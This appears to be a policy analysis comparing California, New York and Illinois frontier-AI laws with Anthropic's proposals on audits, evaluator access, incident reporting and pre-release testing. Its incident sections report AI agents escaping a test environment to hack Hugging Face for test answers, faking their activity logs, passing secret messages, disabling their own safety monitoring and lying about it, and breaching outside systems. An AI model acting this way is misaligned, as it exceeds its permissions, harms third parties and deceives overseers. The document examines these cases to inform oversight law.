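SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When it releases a model, it must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require it to involve any, so a developer could comply fully by stating in its framework that it doesn't use third parties and reporting with each release that none took part.

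Even so, the disclosure goes beyond the July outline, which does not mention outside evaluators. Customers and journalists can see which companies let others test their models, and a company that reports "none" year after year may be embarrassed. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts the Illinois approach with relying on developers to write their own documents and report their own compliance.

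Advocates pushed for a mandatory audit in both states, but it "didn't survive in either of the earlier laws", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a newsletter on state legislation. That wording suggests that drafts in both states once contained an audit clause, but the article also says the audit had "eluded" advocates, which could mean that they never got it into a bill.

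Accounts of New York's audit requirement are more detailed but don't settle when it was removed. The NYU center writes that the state "initially passed" the requirement in the RAISE Act, and that negotiators quietly removed it after months of heavy industry influence. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* also listed an annual independent audit among the act's requirements. If both are right, the legislature approved audits in June 2025 and Governor Hochul's chapter amendment removed them.

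The legislature may have dropped the audit clause before it voted. The Davis Wright Tremaine alert is a poor guide to which clause belonged to which version of the act, because it combines the $100 million spending threshold from the June text with the lower fines that Hochul negotiated in December. Jack Clark's complaints about the bill in June also concerned its definitions, deadline and fines, and an audit requirement would have been an obvious addition if the bill had still contained one. Either way, neither state's final law requires an audit.

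According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the New York clause would have required a developer to keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, publish a redacted version and send the report to the state's homeland security division. The clause seems to have reappeared in Illinois, which enacted almost the same terms a year later.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Most of it copies California's and New York's laws, including their thresholds for computing power and revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a "core regulatory template" and treats the audit requirement as the most notable addition. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, a year after Anthropic proposed a law without audits.

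From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days to start. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check on compliance with the act's framework requirements, including the company's duty to follow its own framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes it more broadly, as covering the act's obligations and the company's internal controls. Internal controls are procedures that make sure staff keep the company's promises, such as a rule that nobody can release a model until someone has checked the test results. An audit can find a weak control before it causes a violation.

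The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The report must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

The act bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. It also requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to be lenient even under these rules.

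Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary. It must also send the redacted report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and to the state attorney general. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model plus five years. Officials therefore first see a version the company has already redacted, though LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), also mentions rules on access to audit results. A company that fails to commission an audit faces a civil penalty.

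A developer can satisfy parts of the Illinois act by complying with an equivalent federal regime, but only if that regime also requires independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster. The California and New York laws have no such condition.

The company with the virus quiz would pass the Illinois audit. The NYU center, which supports the law, acknowledges that the audit is "relatively modest" because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, but doesn't assess the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. The center wants other states to set substantive standards for the frameworks themselves. Until one does, a developer that expects a strict audit has some incentive to promise less. Publishing the framework partly offsets this incentive, since readers can see when a developer promises little, but a legislature that adds audits without minimum standards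 should still expect more cautious promises.

### Whether anyone was qualified to do it

NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, three technology trade groups, opposed the Illinois bill. According to the NYU center, they argued that the audit was premature because there were no certified auditors, established auditing methods or agreed safety standards.

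Anthropic staff made a similar point in 2024, in an online discussion about the company's voluntary safety policy. One employee wrote that he knew of no third party that could carry out a strong audit, and doubted that such an audit was a real option at the time. Anthropic had instead committed to seeking feedback from outside experts and funding new evaluators. These remarks did not concern any bill, but they help explain why the company left audits out of its July 2025 proposal.

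Someone from METR replied in the same discussion that METR was short of capacity and could not promise every company a thorough evaluation at short notice. But they thought evaluations were limited more by companies' willingness to share access and information than by METR's capacity or expertise. Companies could also do a good deal that took little of METR's time, such as having METR review a draft safety policy, go through a checklist of good testing practice, or place an employee inside the company to watch how it worked. Another participant pointed out that METR had done its earlier work under a non-disclosure agreement and without the access a proper evaluation needs.

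The NYU center also defends the Illinois law by arguing that developers, regulators and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement should create demand for expertise that nobody has had much reason to develop. It adds that the audit doesn't require agreed safety benchmarks because it only covers compliance.

The trade groups' objection is much weaker against a compliance audit than against an independent evaluation, because much of an auditor's work, such as comparing records with promises and testing controls, is familiar from other industries. But the statute refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", and the auditing profession has not settled on such standards for frontier AI. The NYU center suggests that the Illinois agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

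Evaluation is harder. METR, for example, could not find the limits of Mythos 5. But events at Anthropic in 2026 support METR's 2024 answer. After Anthropic gave METR its unredacted reports and internal data, METR criticised them in detail, and by October Anthropic had adopted something close to the suggestion to place observers inside the company. Still, only a handful of organisations have the people to do this work, and a national law would need them at every large developer at once.

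### "Self-assessment is not enough"

Anthropic changed its position in June 2026. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "self-assessment is not enough", while recognising that a mature system of independent evaluators did not yet exist. It still proposed that governments require each covered developer to start working regularly with at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment.

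The evaluator would examine the models, gather information about the safeguards and independently assess four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development in key domains that could accelerate or amplify the other three. The developer would give the evaluator access to its most capable models and unredacted copies of its latest risk report and system cards. The risk report, a new document in Anthropic's plan, is an overall assessment that the developer would publish at least every six months. The developer would also have to give reasonable answers to the evaluator's questions.

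The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report, covering:

- whether the report contains adequate information,
- how rigorous its analysis is,
- whether the redactions in the public version are appropriate and how much they matter,
- and whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claim, especially the overall level of risk.

Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review.

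Anthropic also addressed who chooses the evaluator, a question Illinois left open. It warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators would certify their independence and might have to disclose their funding and any shares they own. They could also face a cooling-off period before taking a job with a developer. Government or a common industry fund could pay for the evaluations, so that no evaluator depended on the company under review. Anthropic would also like a government agency to be able to carry out entire evaluations itself eventually.

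In Anthropic's plan, an outsider judges the risk, but the developer still certifies each year, now to a government agency, that it has followed its own safety framework. Illinois enacted the opposite, requiring an outsider to check that the company kept its promises but not to judge the risk. The company with the virus quiz would face trouble under Anthropic's plan, but the evaluator might not notice if another company skipped a step it had promised. A legislature could require both checks, which would partly support each other, because an evaluator wastes less time if someone has already confirmed that the company's test records are accurate.

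### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic was already trying out parts of this plan. In March 2026 it gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, asked for more analysis in places, and covered the redactions Anthropic planned for the public version.

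The next review was less favourable. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the risk of a model automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published its original review together with an updated one, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Someone who read only the February report could have seen the argument but would have found it much harder to tell that it was weak.

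Anthropic's August risk report provides the best evidence of what an outside reviewer adds. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

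The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". So the public report had understated the acceleration.

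The safeguards in the July 2025 proposal probably would not have revealed this. The public sentence was defensible because the central estimate was below two. An attorney general would have struggled to prove an intentional falsehood, and an employee who had read both versions might not have seen a lie to report. METR noticed the gap because it could compare the two versions. The August wording also did not quite meet the standard in Anthropic's own June framework, that a reader of the public report should reach a similar conclusion about risk to someone with all the company's information.

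Even sympathetic outsiders who have only such documents to go on must assume that nothing serious was left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz, who was grateful for how much the August report revealed, found it moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

METR's second publication of 5 November shows that an outside reviewer may be able to share little of what it learns. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, but METR did not test the models itself. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

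Readers could not check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

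His second reason is serious, because if AI-driven acceleration is a danger, publishing instructions for it would make things worse. But the same company decides what to remove and benefits commercially from removing it, so a reader cannot tell how much of the redaction served safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions. He backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full material. Giving an official the legal right to see the unredacted report would address the problem without revealing anything to competitors, and Anthropic's June framework would leave that possibility open through its government evaluators.

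The terms of METR's access also varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report and was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. For the two November publications, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

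On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

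Anthropic compared METR's researchers to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for a regulator and a bank cannot turn them away, whereas METR's researchers are at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but no state law in force in 2026 requires it to let METR stay, or to find a replacement if METR leaves.

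## Mandatory incident reporting

METR's researchers inside Anthropic may find out when something goes wrong there, but a government usually will only if the law requires the company to report it. Such a law has to specify which events count, who must report them, to whom and how quickly, and how much of each report becomes public, but Anthropic's July 2025 outline specifies none of these.

Companies know much more than governments about how their models behave, and they have reasons to keep serious failures quiet. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a LawAI commentary, that mandatory reports help close this gap and that real incidents can settle disagreements about risk. Anthropic also wanted disclosure to give lawmakers evidence, so incident reports would have fitted its plan well.

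### What a system card leaves out

The closest thing to incident reporting in the outline is the system card, which a company would publish when it deployed a model or gave one a substantial new capability. But incidents can happen at other times. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked another company during an internal test. One of those models had not yet been released, so it had no system card. A model could also be stolen long after release, and the theft would not trigger a new card because it would not give the model a new capability.

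System cards and incident reports also differ in content. A system card summarises tests the company planned, while incidents are usually unplanned. Because the card is public, a company has good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker, but it could include them in a confidential report to an agency.

The outline's ban on false statements would not make up for the lack of a reporting requirement, because a company could keep quiet about a theft without saying anything false about following its safety framework. Unlike SB 53, the outline also does not require the framework to explain how the company would handle an incident.

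### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a critical safety incident. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage) materialises and causes harm.
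3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the theft clause would not require the developer to report it until somebody was hurt. By then it might be very hard to show that the stolen model had played a part.

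The legislature narrowed the definition on purpose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a hearing on 11 September, says that amendments made to meet opponents' concerns limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. It also says that reporting should catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", which a reporting duty that mostly applies only after an injury can do only in part. The act's whistleblower chapter does count a theft that damages property, but only to decide which employees it protects.

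### Where the reports go

Every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold, must report incidents, although the act's fines apply only to large developers. A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report as it learns more.

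If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee reasoned that the police can respond faster than Cal OES. The developer must still file the ordinary report.

Members of the public can also report incidents. Newsom's expert group had recommended this combination of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

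California's public records law does not apply to these reports. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are only a few frontier developers, it may be hard to describe a serious incident usefully without revealing which developer was involved.

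Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. According to the committee's analysis, the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, when no transparency report exists.

The internal-use summaries could prove more useful than the incident reports. By late August 2026, for example, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI had said its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on it. Crossing a threshold injures nobody and involves no deception, so it is not an incident under the act, but an internal-use summary should include this sort of finding.

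The reporting duty covers "any assessment" but doesn't say what an assessment must include or how often a company must do one. A company chooses its own method for assessing the risks of internal use, which it must describe in its framework and follow. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty triggered by an assessment gives companies a reason to assess less, or less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements.

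### New York's 72 hours

The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's list of four kinds of incident word for word but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

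New York's second trigger, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, may matter as much as the number of hours. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended. New York's can start running during the investigation. A lawyer could argue from the word "or" that the deadline runs from whichever date is later, but that reading would make the reasonable-belief trigger pointless. The sponsor's account, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes a duty to report whenever the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

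New York has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that a developer that has alerted the police must still report to the state's new AI office within 72 hours.

New York's system is also stronger in several smaller ways. New York's office must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the quarterly one, whereas in California the developer only has to notify the state. The office may also share those summaries with other government bodies. California lets officials pass on incident reports and whistleblower reports but not the summaries, which Arnold and Llerena find confusing because the summaries may hold the information most relevant to national security. New York's yearly report, which starts in 2028, must also include any recommended changes to the act.

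The New York office can also consider additional reporting requirements, including for information provided after an incident. Cal OES can make rules on incidents only to accept a federal reporting regime in place of the state's, if the federal one is at least as strict.

California protects whistleblowers better than New York does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the New York act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so an employee there who knows about an unreported incident must rely on other laws for protection.

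### Anthropic's silence in 2025 and its clause in 2026

Anthropic did not explain in July 2025 why its proposal left out incident reporting. It argued only in general terms for a "lightweight and flexible" law. The company almost certainly knew of the idea, since Newsom's expert group had recommended mandatory reporting in its final report on 17 June. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had also just complained about the short deadline and vague definition in the first RAISE bill. Those complaints may explain the omission, but Anthropic could have addressed them by proposing a longer deadline and a clearer definition.

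Two months later, Anthropic supported SB 53, a California bill that had both. Its letter to the California committee listed the duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days among the bill's requirements. Anthropic wrote that these requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It gave its safety policy and system cards as examples, but no example of a company reporting an incident to a government.

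By June 2026, Anthropic had itself proposed mandatory incident reporting. Its *Advanced AI Framework* would require developers to report a critical safety incident to a designated agency within 15 days of discovering it, or of learning facts that would lead them to reasonably believe one had occurred. The 15-day deadline matches California's, and the rule for when the 15 days start matches New York's. The agency would share the reports with other relevant federal agencies and the national laboratories, and the reports would be exempt from public records laws.

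The framework fixes the theft clause by requiring developers to report when someone copies a model's weights out without permission, or deliberately and maliciously changes them, even if nobody was injured. It would not cover unauthorised access on its own, which the state laws cover if injury results. The other three kinds of incident are essentially the same as California's. Only large developers, defined by AI revenue or research spending, would have to report, whereas the state laws include smaller ones. The framework has no 24-hour rule for emergencies.

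### One accident under each set of rules

A hypothetical accident shows how the deadlines compare. On 1 March 2027, a machine run by an unreleased model burns a technician in the developer's laboratory. The company assumes the machine was faulty. At noon on 4 March, an engineer finds records showing that the model had ignored a command to stop. The company finishes its investigation at noon on 10 March and concludes that it had lost control of the model.

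| Rules | Start of the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 proposal | No duty to report | Never |
| RAISE Act | 4 March, when the company has grounds for a reasonable belief | 7 March |
| June 2026 framework | 4 March, for the same reason | 19 March |
| SB 53 | 4 March or 10 March, depending on what counts as discovery | 19 March or 25 March |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, if someone else is in imminent danger | 4 March, if the engineer finds that the danger continues | 5 March, to the police or another suitable authority |

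Under the July 2025 proposal, the public might learn something about the model if the company later released it and published a system card. The card would have to summarise the tests and safeguards, but it would not have to mention the accident. If the company abandoned the model, there would be no card.

Because the two states define incidents identically, a developer that operates in both will have written its New York report well before its California report is due. From January 2027, most of the industry will probably work to New York's deadline.

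### The Hugging Face attack

An incident in 2026 tested these definitions. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had done it. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

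Arnold and Llerena reviewed the state definitions soon afterwards. The three kinds of incident that require harm did not apply, since there were no injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion. That left the deception clause, which applies only if several conditions are all met.

Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, or might just have used every available means to solve the task. Public information at the time did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to satisfy was that the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought a break-in with limited costs was far less serious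 than mass injury or a billion dollars of damage, and concluded that the laws arguably did not require a report.

California agreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published the results of an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. Mission Local reports that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

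Faked logs make it much easier to argue that the models deceived their developer to subvert its monitoring. The risk condition is still open to dispute, but the act's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Hundreds of agents had just done both. So Cal OES's answer looks weaker now than it did at the hearing. Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can sue under the act, has announced an investigation into the hack.

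The evidence that would help decide whether OpenAI had to report came from an investigation that OpenAI was free to refuse. Arnold and Llerena argue generally that reports are meant to produce such information, so a law should not require someone to have it before a report is due.

### Claude, Medicare and the weakened monitors

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed a fourth by early September. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

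Neither state's definition would require a report. No weights were stolen, no one was injured, and no damage reached a catastrophic scale. The deception clause does not apply either, because the models attacked outsiders and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. But Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, which a regulator would want to know. Anthropic's own June framework, published less than two months before the first disclosure, also would not have required a report.

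In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reported that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. The breach was arguably a cyberattack of the type the acts mention, but it was far too small for the catastrophe clause, and nobody was injured. The deception clause would apply only if the agent also deceived OpenAI to get past its controls.

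A wider definition might not have helped Australia much. Reports under SB 53 go to Cal OES, and foreign governments are not among the recipients to which the state may forward them. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. Neither act requires a developer to tell the victim, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may.

The cases closest to the definition were two that OpenAI described on 20 October. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that the company's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them falsely denied doing so. Weakening the monitoring is a way to subvert it, and this was apparently not a test designed to produce that behaviour.

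The agent that made no false statement probably falls outside the clause, because it seems to have deceived nobody. The other agent lied, but apparently only afterwards, so OpenAI could argue that the agent had not used deception to weaken the monitoring. A regulator could answer that the lie helped to keep the monitoring weak. It is just as uncertain whether the last condition was met, because OpenAI said that the behaviour might be "benign" persistence but also that it had no satisfying explanation for it. If the RAISE Act had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report the behaviour if it knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, even if it was not certain. A cautious company would report the case in which the agent lied.

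### Arguments against a wider duty

A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern about over-reporting is fair, because models misbehave in tests every day, and an agency with few AI specialists could easily miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring rapid reports for a small group of the most severe incidents and letting companies cover the rest in periodic reports, anonymised and aggregated where appropriate.

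The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, another technology trade group, objected in 2025 that even 15 days was too inflexible because a company might not know all the facts by then. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations without a penalty. The objection to the deadline is weak for a report this short, especially since the developer can amend it. It would be stronger if a legislature required the details that Arnold and Llerena want, such as how the company detected the problem, how long containment took, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena address this by allowing a minimal notice at first and requiring a full report once the company has dealt with the emergency.

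Vague reporting triggers are a better reason for caution. Neither state defines "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques", and experts disagree about whether a model can intend to deceive. Arnold and Llerena would instead make companies report what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking capabilities, and failures of safety measures. This legal test would be even vaguer than the current one, which is partly why they also want an agency to refine it through rules.

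But a reporting trigger can be both broad and clear. A duty to report whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, the Claude incidents and the Medicare breach, without anyone having to decide what the model intended. A duty to report any theft of model weights, as Anthropic now proposes, is similarly clear. Clark's complaint about vague definitions is an argument for triggers like these.

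The trade groups also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries could target Cal OES to get companies' risk assessments, and they thought quarterly summaries were unnecessary. SB 53 limits access to those summaries to staff who need to know, though a state agency is still an attractive target. Too much secrecy can also keep outside experts from studying an incident. Such experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, worked out much of what mattered about the Hugging Face attack because the companies had disclosed it publicly. Most of them would have known nothing about it if OpenAI had only filed a confidential report. A law could require a short public notice after the danger has passed and keep the technical details confidential.

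### What has reached the state so far

California receives reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers and members of the public can use it to report incidents confidentially, and developers can also submit their internal-use summaries there. The state did not have to publish anything about these filings in 2026. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

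The first yearly report may not settle that. It only has to cover incidents, so it could leave out whether companies had sent their internal-use summaries. If it listed no incidents, readers could not tell whether none had occurred, companies had failed to report them, or the definition had excluded them.

The public learned about the 2026 cases mainly from voluntary disclosures and journalists. Mission Local describes another case, from May, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The hijacking became public only when Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI also set the terms of the METR and Redwood investigation. It limited the researchers to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

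Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. His only explanation to Mission Local was that the state would have had several ways to trigger the bill. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true of some of its definitions. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the terms that decide which models and companies the act applies to, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, which the legislature would have to change on its own initiative.

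OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the governor had ordered new safety rules in response to the incidents, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, that California still needed to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government". They also named sorting incident reports by urgency as one of the design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

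## Required testing before release

Incident reports reach a government after something has gone wrong. Testing before release can reveal a danger while the company still has the choice of keeping the model back. Critics who complain that a law lacks required testing may have any of five duties in mind:

1. The company publishes the results of whatever tests it ran. If it ran none, it only has to admit that.
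2. The company carries out tests for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but chooses the methods itself.
3. The company's tests meet a standard that a legislature or an agency has set, such as a trial with a minimum number of volunteers.
4. The company gives the government access to the model before release, so that officials can test it themselves.
5. The company does not release a model that fails. This is a release condition, a legal rule against deploying a model unless it meets a stated safety standard.

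### What the July 2025 text covers

Critics were only partly right that Anthropic's July 2025 proposal lacked required testing before release. Besides requiring system cards, the proposal would indirectly require testing, because a company would have to "develop and follow" a safety framework that describes its capability evaluations. A company would break the law if it skipped a test its framework promised, and probably also if its framework described no tests.

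Anthropic's proposal would give nobody outside a company a say over how it tests its models. It sets no minimum number or quality of tests and no pass mark, so a single set of questions about viruses would meet the requirement. Officials would have no access to a model before release and no power to delay its release.

The outline sets no condition for release either, though a company could set one for itself. For example, its framework could promise to hold back any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until certain safeguards were working. Releasing the model without them would be a violation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. A framework that only commits the company to "consider" its test results before release would be much harder to violate.

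### The same duties in California and New York

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act come out almost the same as Anthropic's outline.

| Duty | July 2025 proposal | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | "Publish a system card" that summarises them | Publish "summaries" of risk assessments and their results | Same as SB 53 |
| Carry out tests | "Develop and follow" a framework that describes evaluations | "Write, implement, comply with" a framework that covers danger thresholds | Same verbs as SB 53 |
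| Meet a set standard of testing | No | No | No |
| Give the government access before release | No | No | No |
| Hold back a model that fails | Only if the company's framework promises it | Only if the company's framework promises it | Only if the company's framework promises it |

Developers must "implement" and "comply with" their frameworks, so they have a duty to run the tests they describe in them. In both states the framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer assesses danger thresholds, applies mitigations, and reviews the evidence "as part of the decision to deploy". The California Legislature requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. The Assembly's version of New York's 2026 amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them.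 A developer would find it harder to satisfy New York with a statement of general principles.

Both states leave the release decision to the developer, which could conclude that its safeguards were inadequate and release the model anyway, as long as its own framework allowed that. Neither state sets a standard for the tests. Developers must explain how they incorporate national and international standards, so if a standards body published a good test for biological risk, companies would have to address it in their frameworks, though they could arguably do that by explaining why they didn't use it.

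*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes California's law, not Anthropic's proposal. ARI wrote that even if a company identifies a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it has already deployed, the act contains "no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way". It added that a company could in effect declare that it does "essentially nothing" about such risks. That is a little overstated, because the act defines a framework as including mitigation, so the Attorney General could argue that a document without any isn't a framework. A framework with very little mitigation would still meet the definition.

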